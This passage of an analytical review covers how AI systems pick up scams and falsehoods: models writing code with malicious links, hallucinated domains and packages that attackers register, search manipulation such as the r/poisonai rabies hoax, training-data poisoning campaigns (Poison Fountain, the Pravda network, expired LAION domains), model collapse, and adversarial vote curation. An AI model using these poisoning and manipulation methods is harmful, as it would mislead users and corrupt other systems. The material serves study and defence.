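When the researchers retested GPT-4o in November 2025, about half of the requests produced malicious code, down from all of them a few months earlier. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. But some of the drop could have happened without an update, because the researchers had kept only requests that had already produced malicious code once, and a model may not give the same answer every time.

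Nobody seems to have published an independent test of these requests on models from 2026. In a related fault, models invent the names of software packages, and attackers can then publish malware under those names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 invented far fewer package names than earlier models did. Current models may also produce fewer scam links, but confirming that would need a separate test.

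### Did the models learn the links or guess them?

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. That is plausible, since scam pages are common on the web, but the audit doesn't show where each address came from.

One example in the paper looks more like guessing. The researchers started with a scam page for YoMix, a service for mixing bitcoins to hide where they came from. The resulting request was for a program that used YoMix's interface, and it gave the brand name with ".IO" on the end. Ten of the eleven models wrote code with a malicious address, while GPT-5 refused. The addresses were on a different domain from the original scam page, but a model could have produced them by adding "api" to the name in the request. Grok's code included a comment that the address was "assumed" and that the user should check it.

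The researchers also found that 2,029 malicious domains appeared in code from all four of the original models, nearly 60% of the average number per model. They think the overlap arose because different companies had collected the same scam pages. But the models also received the same requests, often containing the same brand names, so they could have generated the same domains without training on the same pages.

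Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, has shown that models can also produce malicious links by guessing. It asked two models for web addresses connected with 913 brands, using questions designed to make them invent some. Of the 2.1 million addresses the models gave, 13,229, or about 0.6%, were malicious. According to Unit 42, attackers registered the malicious domains after both models were released, so these scams couldn't have been in their training data.

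The models also produced about 250,000 domains that nobody had registered. An attacker can buy one of these, put a fake login page on it and wait for a chatbot to send people there. In one case, an attacker built a phishing site on a domain 23 days after Unit 42 had identified it as a likely target. This requires no poisoning, because the attacker only has to predict the model's mistakes.

Netcraft found the same weakness with simpler questions. It asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands' websites and received 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

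Some of the links in the audit by Chen and colleagues probably came from training. Even on the 1,035 requests that didn't name a scam address, the newer models' rates ranged from about 14% to 49%. Training is a more likely source when an address contains something a model couldn't work out from the request, such as an unrelated name. Researchers could test this by looking for the address in the training corpus, but the developers of these models haven't published theirs. Researchers could also train two versions of a smaller open model, one with the scam pages and one without, and compare the links they produce.

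Checking the links in code before the user sees it would help whether the model learned, found or invented them. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address against security databases, and knew of no major model that did this. Asking another AI model to judge the code worked badly. A safety model from Nvidia flagged only 8 of the 3,441 malicious programs that the newer models wrote.

Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check its links reduced its malicious rate from 50.0% to 29.4%. But search can introduce new mistakes. *ClaimMirage* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI search tools recommended malicious links and accepted sites' false claims to be official. Security databases may also take time to list newly registered domains.

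### The president who died of rabies

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai had invented the story to fool AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reproduces one of the posts, in which Trump dies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance bites and infects him. Vance is 205 years old in the post and has also died.

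The false answer almost certainly came from web search rather than training. According to the AI Incident Database, the answer cited a fake article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated report from ABC News. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the error on 25 June, less than three weeks after Trump's supposed death. DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. For the story to have come from training, one of those companies would have had to collect it, train a model on it and release the model within that time.

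DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. A search company can change which pages its tool uses much more easily than it can change what another company's model has learned. Even so, the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, calls the case data poisoning, which many readers will take to mean that someone altered the model itself.

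*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes how a journalist got ChatGPT and Google's AI search tools to tell users that he was very good at eating hot dogs. Despite the title, training is the less likely explanation, because tools like these can read new web pages as they answer.

Three Cornell researchers found that as few as 13 words written by a user were often enough to manipulate the AI agents behind AI search tools, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* (2026). The text only has to appear among the pages an agent reads for one question, whereas even the simplest backdoor in the pretraining experiments needed about 250 documents.

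A false post can affect search first and training later. Reddit has left r/poisonai open because it considers the group "clearly satire", and by August the group had about 46,000 followers. If developers train future models on the group's posts, the training data will probably also include a great many accurate reports about Trump.

### Poison Fountain and a fake think tank

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is a direct attempt to damage models through training. It asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of bad data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous member of the project told The Register that its participants work for major US AI companies. They regard machine intelligence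 as a threat to humanity and don't think regulation can stop it.

Poison Fountain shows that people are trying to poison training data, but Landymore reports no effect on any model. It was also unclear how many websites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter out the data. The 250-document experiment doesn't show that the project will work, because the experiment planted a single backdoor, while Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse at programming in general. The web already contains plenty of faulty code, and AI developers can find some of the errors by running it. They could also refuse to collect pages from the project's known addresses.

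Other campaigns have larger budgets. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake US think tank that published about a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The Guardian called it an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The amount of text and money shows that the organisers took the idea seriously, but it doesn't show whether any chatbot changed its answers.

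### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to read the sites, so researchers suspect the articles are meant for web crawlers. They call this "LLM grooming", an attempt to influence language models by flooding the web with text.

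The most widely quoted evidence comes from a March 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles.

*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much less repetition. In a test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. References to the network were most common on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers attribute most of the references to these gaps, which they call data voids, rather than to successful grooming.

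The two studies used different questions, which may explain much of the difference in their results. NewsGuard chose only claims that the network was known to have spread. Some of its prompts treated a claim as true, and others asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. That is a reasonable way to test how a chatbot responds to leading prompts, but it will produce more false answers than a typical user would see. Alyukov and colleagues had a small sample, so their 5% is not a precise estimate for ordinary use either.

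A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation. SolanaApis filled a gap left by pump.fun, and a propaganda network could publish on neglected subjects for the same reason. Chatbot answers can't show whether the Pravda network does this on purpose. More reliable reporting on those subjects would help in either case.

The links to Pravda articles are good evidence that the network has reached some chatbots' search results, but not that it has changed the models themselves. NewsGuard also tested 11 chatbots on a false story about Chinese military cargo planes flying to Iran, six days after the story first appeared. A chatbot that repeats such a recent story most likely found it through search.

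Pravda has been publishing long enough that some of its articles could be in training data too. Researchers could test for this by turning off a model's web search and asking it about false claims that had appeared only on the network's sites before the model's training data ended. They would also need to ask about similar claims that nobody had published, because a model that tends to agree with users might accept both.

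## Retraining on generated and voted-on text: when models collapse

The people behind the Pravda network may want to influence chatbots, but machine-written text can also change later models without anyone intending it. If developers keep training on chatbot posts, errors could build up from one generation of models to the next. How serious this becomes depends largely on whether developers keep the older text and how they select new posts.

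### From church towers to jackrabbits

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem famous. It defines model collapse as a process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, models forget rare cases; in late collapse, their output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less.

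For their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. This cut its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34, where lower is better. For each block of 64 tokens in the training text, they then had the model predict the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another dataset, and continued for nine generations. They repeated the experiment five times.

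Later models trained without any of the original articles did worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation and trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

The later models wrote more of the text that was highly probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

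The model was tiny even by 2024 standards, and the experiment was also harsher than ordinary training because the researchers generated text with beam search. This method looks for the most probable continuation, so each artificial dataset probably had less variety than the model could have produced.

### Why rare cases vanish first

A much simpler model shows how this happens. Suppose it represents adult heights as a bell curve with an average of 170 cm. The curve's width, or standard deviation, is 10 cm, and its variance is the square of that, 100. The model generates ten heights, a new model fits a bell curve to those ten numbers, and the process repeats.

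The new curve has its centre at the average of the ten heights. Any ten numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true one, measured by squared distance. If the new model takes the mean of those squared distances as its variance, the result will be a tenth too small on average. With *n* samples per round,

expected variance after *k* rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*

With ten samples, the expected variance goes from 100 to 90, 81, 72.9 and, after four rounds, 65.6. The standard deviation is then about 8.1 cm. On a curve of that width, the share of people more than 10 cm from the average falls from 32% to 22%. The share more than 30 cm from the average, who are over 2 metres or under 1.4 metres tall, falls from 0.27% to 0.02%. Moderately unusual heights lose about a third of their share, while very unusual ones lose more than nine tenths. (An actual run would scatter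 around these figures, and the centre of the curve would also drift.)

Statisticians can correct the error by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance at 100. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, even with this correction, the variance still goes to zero in the long run. The expected variance stays at 100 only because a few runs grow very wide while most shrink. Most shrink because a percentage fall outweighs an equal percentage rise, so a variance that falls by half and then rises by half ends up at 75% of its starting value.

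Real corpora contain far more than ten samples, so the same process would be very slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of rounds before a bell curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to *n*. They also studied a model that records only how often each word occurs. By their formula, a word that appeared once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, a word that appeared ten times has an 82% chance, and one that appeared a hundred times is almost certain to survive. A model might therefore lose the name of an obscure wallet long before it was likely to lose the word "Bitcoin".

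These calculations include only the errors that come from a limited sample. Language models also make errors because of their design and training, and these errors could speed up the decline or, in some cases, offset it.

### Adding new data to old

In all these calculations, each generation learns only from the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that it is more realistic to assume new text is added to the old. They compared the two cases in linear regression, a method that predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. In each round, the latest model generated new outputs with some random noise, and the researchers fitted another model.

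If the new data replace the old, the expected error after *n* rounds is

*n* × *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise, *d* is the number of inputs and *T* is the number of examples generated per round. If the data accumulate, the expected error is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the batch added in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data at that point. Its noise therefore moves the fitted model only 1/*i* as far, and squaring that gives 1/*i*².

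The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, each model is trained only on its predecessor's output, but with as much data as in the accumulating case.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger dataset therefore only slows the decline. Keeping the old data stops it, even though no new human data arrives and the original batch is only 1% of the total after a hundred rounds.

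Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch and had it write as much text as the original collection. Replacing the stories made every later model worse, and the decline was faster when the researchers used settings that made the output less varied. When they kept all the earlier stories, the error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in TinyStories, so even the first generation learned from machine-written text.)

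Results were similar for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. For a model that generates faces, keeping the old data prevented a general breakdown, but later faces still lost less common features such as glasses. The model's error also rose, though much more slowly than without the old data.

Bounded error is also a low standard for developers who expect more data to improve a model. If all ten batches in the regression example were real data, the error would fall to about a tenth of the first model's, provided *T* was much larger than *d*. If nine of the batches are synthetic, the error rises to 1.55 times the first model's.

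### A small share and a permanent floor

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied this lost improvement. They also used regression, but trained each model once on a mixture in which a fixed share *p* of the examples was synthetic. With many examples per input, the error is approximately

*σ*² × *d*/*n* + *p*² × *c*²

Here *n* is the total number of examples, and *c*² measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. Adding examples shrinks the first term but not the second, so beyond a certain point more data hardly helps. The researchers call this strong model collapse, and warn that it can happen when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic.

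The formula also shows how small the effect can be. Suppose *σ*² and *c*² are both 1, and a model with 100 inputs learns from a million examples. The first term is 0.0001. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the second term is also 0.0001, so the total error doubles, but only to 0.0002. If half the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.25 and accounts for almost all of the error. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this research, gives the threshold as 0.1%, but the theorem has no threshold. Any fixed share of synthetic data leaves some error that more data can't remove, and at 0.1% that error is only a millionth of *c*².

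Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differ from the real distribution as synthetic, so the result could also apply to filler that people write for rewards. In their model, giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't avoid the problem, because with enough data the best weight for them is close to zero.

Their language experiment is less conclusive. They trained versions of GPT-2 on simple stories mixed with stories that another GPT-2 model had written. With moderate amounts of synthetic text, the models improved more slowly as data was added. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but they based that prediction on their theory.

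### Eight meanings of collapse

These results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps reducing it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in error, a catastrophic increase, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of invented material.

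Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped increasing. In an early version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity also rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That is a serious loss, but not the endless decline that "collapse" suggests.

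Schaeffer and colleagues argue that predictions of disaster mostly depend on developers deleting all their old data. They also calculate that, in a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies it sees, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its variety. They say that with all the text on the public web, people could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun.

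Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the paper that argued for accumulating data, so it is unsurprising that the team favours that assumption. But they still expect future models to lose some rare cases, and say nobody knows how many or how quickly. Losing a fraud warning that only a handful of people have posted could matter more than a change in average error.

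### Tests with more realistic mixtures

By May 2026, AI was writing as many online articles as people were, according to a report by the company Graphite that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites. A realistic experiment would therefore mix a lot of synthetic text with human writing.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on data that was zero to 50% synthetic. Training worked with modest shares of synthetic text. Larger models tolerated more, but the safe share grew only with the logarithm of model size and also depended on the task. The study is consistent with the finding that repeated training on only synthetic text fails.

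Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rephrased web pages and generated textbooks, each mixed with natural text in different proportions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites evidence that some mixtures reduce the risk of collapse and make training more efficient. But those developers choose what to generate and can discard bad output, whereas someone who collects chatbot posts from Hive gets whatever users thought would earn votes.

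Average scores can also hide damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic data, mathematical skills that were already strong tended to improve, while weak ones got worse. They used a method from educational testing to estimate which skills the model had mastered. The decline in weak skills resembles the loss of rare cases, but in abilities rather than words, and it happened even though the data accumulated.

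*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This is true under some definitions of collapse, but the experiments with modest shares of synthetic data give little reason to expect a general breakdown.

### An archive that only grows

Hive's blockchain keeps every old post and adds new ones, so its archive resembles the experiments in which data accumulated. A developer who trains on the whole archive in each round should avoid the runaway errors seen in experiments that replaced old data with new. Some new posts on Hive also come from people, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues added only machine-written text after the first round.

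Developers can still recreate the replacement case by training only on recent posts. Suppose an archive holds 80 million posts by people and gains 10 million a year, of which 80% are AI-written. After five years, 31% of its 130 million posts are AI-written. A developer who trains on the whole archive gets 31% AI-written posts, but one who updates a model with only the latest year's posts gets 80%. Users who promote Hive as a source of fresh text are recommending the part of the archive likely to contain the most AI writing.

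If AI text stays at 80% of new posts, its share of the archive will slowly approach 80% too. Accumulation then keeps errors bounded, but the error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues describe keeps rising. Many developers train on a sample because the full collection is too large. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to level off in this case too, but nobody had proved that it must.

The experiments also differ from Hive in that their synthetic text came from earlier models in the same series. Hive's users choose among chatbots from many companies, and some edit the output. Different chatbots may make different mistakes, which could slow the loss of variety, though they may also share tendencies. A chatbot such as Rafiki is closer to the experiments, because its team plans to train it on text from the chain where it posts its replies.

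### What votes do to the next model

People also choose which outputs to post and which posts to vote for. This selection could keep bad text out of the next model, but it also pushes the model towards whatever wins votes.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed how far retraining on generated data selected by users moves a model toward their preferences, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures.

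In their mathematical model, people see *K* outputs and pick one. Each output *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), which measures how much people like it. The chance that they pick *x* is *e*^*r*(*x*) divided by the sum of *e*^*r* over all *K* outputs.

If the current model produces *x* with probability *p*(*x*), then *x* will appear on average *K* × *p*(*x*) times among the *K* outputs. When *K* is large, the sum is close to *K* times the average of *e*^*r* over everything the model produces. If a developer trains the next model only on the outputs people picked, the new probability is

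*K* × *p*(*x*) × *e*^*r*(*x*) / (*K* × average *e*^*r*) = *p*(*x*) × *e*^*r*(*x*) / average *e*^*r*

Each round therefore multiplies an output's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The factor is above 1 for outputs with an above-average *e*^*r* and below 1 for the rest. The average rises each round, so an output that gained probability at first can later lose it to better-liked ones. In the end, only the outputs with the highest reward remain.

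The same calculation works for bought votes. Suppose 10% of a model's posts are promotional, and authors buy enough votes from people like Clara to make each promotional post twice as likely to be picked as any other. The odds of a promotional post start at 1:9 and double each round, so the share of promotional posts rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and, after four rounds, 64%.

This assumes that the developer trains only on the winners, that people have many posts to choose from, and that bought votes remain as effective as before. If people chose between only two posts at a time, the promotional share would rise to 13% in the first round, not 18%. Authors would compete more with each other as paid posts became common. Many developers don't select by votes, and for them this loop would matter only if authors imitated the posts that earned the most.

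Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, and an automatic classifier selected 2,500 for retraining. When the selection favoured airplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. When it instead favoured pictures classified with high confidence, regardless of class, the ten classes' shares of the output still became more and more unequal, presumably because some classes were easier to recognise. Similarly, voters who like clear, familiar posts could unintentionally reduce the range of subjects.

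### Mixing in fixed data

A developer can slow this drift by including the same older text in every round. If that text makes up half the training data, the next model's promotional share is the average of the shares in the older text and the picked posts. The table shows the results for the same example.

| Round | Picked posts only | Half fixed, 10% of it promotional | Half fixed, none of it promotional |
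|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 14.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 47.1% | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 21.5% | 7.1% |

In the middle case, the promotional share levels off at 25%. If only a tenth of the data is fixed, with the same 10% of promotional posts, the share levels off at about 82%. The content of the fixed text also matters. A developer who used old Steemit posts would include some that authors had already promoted with bought votes.

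Ferbach and colleagues proved that enough fixed data keeps the model within a set distance of the original, while the average reward still rises above its starting level. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the ten classes stayed roughly equal and the pictures still scored better with the judge. This is a good compromise if the votes are honest, but if they were bought, the same proof guarantees a limited shift towards what the buyers wanted.

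### When some voters are hostile

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies people who vote to make a model worse. In its scenario, a company sends malicious users to a rival's service to choose outputs that ordinary users dislike.

The average reward for honest users provably continues to rise if attackers tend to favour outputs that honest users also like, so that the two groups' rewards have a positive covariance. That guarantee disappears if attackers favour outputs that honest users dislike.

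The guarantee is less reassuring about vote buying than it sounds. The wallet thief could promote well-written advice that ordinary readers enjoy, so that the two groups' preferences largely agree. The model would then learn to write posts that readers like, possibly with the thief's link in them.

Wei and Zhang also used CIFAR-10. They set a fixed order for users' preferences among the classes, with airplanes first and automobiles second. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures. A second model, trained on pairs of pictures labelled with the one users preferred, helped select 25,000 of the 50,000 for the next round. The attackers could reverse the labels on 20% of the pairs.

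With honest labels, the generator produced more and more airplanes. When the attackers reversed labels at random, it still produced a reasonable number of airplanes and automobiles, though the results varied widely between runs. But when they used an algorithm to choose the most damaging labels to reverse, the generator eventually produced mostly pictures from the three least popular classes.

The researchers compared several attacks after a single round. Pictures scored from 1 for the least popular class to 10 for airplanes, so an equal mix of classes would average 5.5. Honest selection raised the average to 6.36, while the five attacks left it between 5.47 and 5.65. One round of any attack roughly cancelled the honest users' influence, and repeating the algorithm's attack reversed that influence.

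Adding real pictures brought the mix of classes closer to that of the real data, but didn't restore the users' preferences. Image quality hardly changed, so a developer who checked only for blurred or distorted pictures would have missed the attack. Filtering out unusual votes might remove some attackers' votes, but it could also remove votes that reflect the honest preferences of minorities.

The attack was more sophisticated than ordinary vote buying. The attackers had good information about what users liked and knew how many of their changes would get through. Someone who buys votes to promote a post wants that post to win and has no reason to make the rest of the model's output unpopular. The experiment used pictures, and Wei and Zhang didn't test whether the same attack works on language models. On Steemit or Hive, an attacker would need 20% of the voting stake to control 20% of the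 choices. That much stake is expensive, but an attacker could rent it.

### AI writing on Medium and Reddit

How much this matters on a paid platform depends partly on how much of its text is AI-written. There is no reliable figure for Hive, but researchers have measured the share on some other sites.

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a trained detector to estimate the AI-written share of posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit. Medium, a blogging site, pays some of its writers, while most Reddit users earn nothing for posting. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises the estimates as roughly 40% for Medium and Quora and about 2.5% for Reddit. The Reddit estimate used 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024.

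Detector errors can't explain this gap, because the detector wrongly flagged similar shares of human texts from Medium (1.82%) and Reddit (1.70%). It also flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, when Reddit had almost no AI text. False alarms may therefore account for half or more of the Reddit figure but only a small part of Medium's.

Payment may well attract AI writing, but comparing Medium with Reddit doesn't establish this, because the two sites differ in many other ways. People go to Medium to publish articles, which take a long time to write by hand, while a Reddit post may be a short question or a joke. Reddit's volunteer moderators introduced rules against AI text soon after ChatGPT appeared. Many Medium writers also want to attract clients or search traffic, and might use chatbots even if Medium paid nothing.

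Factors other than payment can also raise the share of AI-generated text. The researchers suggest that part of Quora's increase came from Poe, a chatbot service that Quora launched in 2023. The share also varies among unpaid sites. More than 5% of new English Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated, according to another detector. That is about twice the estimate for Reddit, though the two detectors may not be comparable.

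These estimates also rely on posts from 2024 or earlier, and chatbots have improved a lot since then. Newer generated text may be harder to detect, so a repeat of the study could underestimate the increase.

A better test would follow one site as it started or stopped paying, and compare writers who qualified for payment with similar writers who didn't. Yang and colleagues used this approach to study how rewards affected posting on Farcaster, but they didn't check whether people or AI had written the posts. Running an AI-text detector on the same matched accounts would show whether people used more AI after their first reward, though it would still miss those who had started using AI in the hope of earning one.

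## Records that cannot be deleted

Keeping old text helps developers avoid model collapse, but a blockchain also keeps scams and stolen personal details. Bitcoin is the clearest example. Its blockchain exists to record payments, but people have also used it to store text, pictures and whole files. Everyone who keeps a full copy of the chain has to store these too.

### Files inside Bitcoin payments

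In *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Arbitrary Blockchain Content on Bitcoin*, Matzutt, Hiller and colleagues (2018) searched all of the roughly 251 million Bitcoin transactions made up to 31 August 2017. About 1.4% of them carried data besides a payment, totaling 118.53 MiB.

Most of it was in two places meant for short notes. One is a field called OP_RETURN, which then held up to 80 bytes, or about 80 letters. The other is a space in the transaction that pays miners, the people who add new blocks.

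People stored larger files by disguising them as payments. A Bitcoin payment identifies its receiver by a string of characters derived from the receiver's key, and the software can't check whether anyone holds that key until somebody tries to spend the money. A user can cut a file into pieces, put the pieces where the receivers' strings should go, and send a tiny sum to each. The money is lost for good, but the file is on the chain. Several services automated this, including Apertus, which spread a single file over 664 transactions and stored a list for reassembling it.

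At 2017 prices, even the cheapest methods of storing data on Bitcoin cost about one US cent per byte. A 233-word post, the average length in the 2018 sample of Steemit posts, would have cost at least $14. By contrast, an account with no stake can post on Hive for free.

Matzutt and colleagues recovered 1,616 readable files, of which 87% were text and 9% were images, and examined them by hand. They found leaked cryptographic keys, the text of a book, a backup of diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, and copies of public online chats, emails and forum posts about Bitcoin, but no working malware. In at least two cases, someone had published another person's details, including phone numbers, bank accounts and passwords. At least eight files had sexual content, and the researchers considered three of these objectionable almost everywhere. Two were lists with a total of 274 links to child abuse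 sites. The third was a picture that, according to an online forum, showed child abuse. The researchers could not verify this.

These are a handful of files among millions of transactions, but possessing even one illegal file can be a crime. Matzutt and colleagues argued that laws in countries such as Germany, the UK and the US could make it illegal to hold a copy of the blockchain, since anyone can reassemble the files from it. No court had ruled on this when they wrote. A developer who downloads Hive's whole history could face a similar problem, because filters remove text only after the developer has copied it. Nobody seems to have searched Hive or Steem as thoroughly for illegal material.

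### The fight over larger data fields

Bitcoin's users have argued for years about whether to discourage this kind of storage. Bitcoin Core, the main software for taking part in the network, used to pass on OP_RETURN notes only if they were 83 bytes or less, including a few bytes of overhead. In 2025, version 30.0 raised the default limit to 100,000 bytes, which in effect removed it, though users can still set it back to 83.

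Jameson Lopp, an outspoken opponent of stricter limits, explains the reasoning in *BIP-110 Post Mortem*. The old limit pushed some projects to hide data in fake payments, which burden the network more because its computers must track them indefinitely. Data in a marked field is easier to ignore. According to Protos' *Bitcoin Core versus Knots disagreements go parabolic*, supporters of the rival software Knots argued that the limit deters most people from storing data, even if determined ones get around it. Many of Core's maintainers thought that people would keep finding new ways around the filters.

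Ohm (2025), in *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork*, proposed a stricter rule, known as BIP 110. For one year, the network would reject blocks containing most kinds of continuous data longer than 256 bytes, because modern compression can fit an image into 300 to 400 bytes. Ohm's best argument was that someone who stores a file pays one miner once, but everyone else who keeps a full copy of the blockchain has to store the file forever without payment.

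Ohm conceded that no rule could completely stop people from hiding data. Lopp reports that within three hours of the proposal's publication, the developer Peter Todd put its full text into a transaction that complied with the proposed limits.

Miners' support never reached the 55% needed to activate the rule. On 8 August 2026, the supporters' software began rejecting blocks that didn't signal support, and the chain split in two. The next day, Atack (2026) reported in *BIP 110*, an email to other Bitcoin developers, that mining on the supporters' chain had stalled after only four blocks. Even if the proposal had succeeded, it would have restricted only new data, so the files that Matzutt and colleagues found would have stayed on the blockchain.

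### What an author can take back

Few authors on any of these platforms can remove every copy of what they wrote, but the amount of control they have varies.

| Where the text is | What the author can do | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Nothing | The data, in every full copy of the chain |
| Steem and Hive | Edit the post, or sometimes delete it from view | Every earlier version, in the old blocks |
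| Farcaster | Delete the post | A marker without the text, and outsiders' copies |
| IPFS | Stop hosting the file | Copies on any other computer that hosts it |
| An ordinary website | Delete the page | Copies in web archives and crawls |

If someone posts their home address on Hive by mistake and edits it out a minute later, front ends will show the corrected post. But a program that reads the blocks will get both versions, and comparing them will reveal the address.

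IPFS, the file-sharing system whose gateway supplied part of C4, calculates a file's address from its contents, so a changed file gets a new address. A file lasts only as long as at least one computer hosts it, so an author can lose a file they wanted to keep or be unable to remove one that a stranger still hosts.

Besides removing a post from the record, a person might want to hide it from readers or keep it out of training data. If a Hive front end hides the wallet thief's posts, that site's readers are safer immediately. A developer who has already collected the posts must delete them from the corpus separately, which helps only models trained on it afterwards. Anyone who downloaded the corpus earlier still has the old version.

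If a model has already learned from the posts, the surest remedy is to retrain it without them, which is expensive. Developers can instead try machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain text. It is hard to check whether this removes the information or only makes it harder to extract. Blocking the thief's link in a chatbot's answers is quicker, but it only works for links the company knows about.

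Deleting the thief's posts from the blockchain would not change models already trained on them, and developers can exclude the posts from a new corpus without deleting them. But as long as the posts remain, each new developer has to find and exclude them again. Permanence makes this a little easier because each post keeps the same identifier, so developers could share a list of known scam posts that would still work years later. The list wouldn't catch reworded copies.

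### Pages that change after a developer picks them

Unlike permanent records, pages on the ordinary web can change. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could exploit this to be sure of getting material into a training set without guessing which pages a developer would collect.

Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content itself. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and developers have to download the images from the original websites. Some of those websites' owners later let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy a name and serve a different image from the old address.

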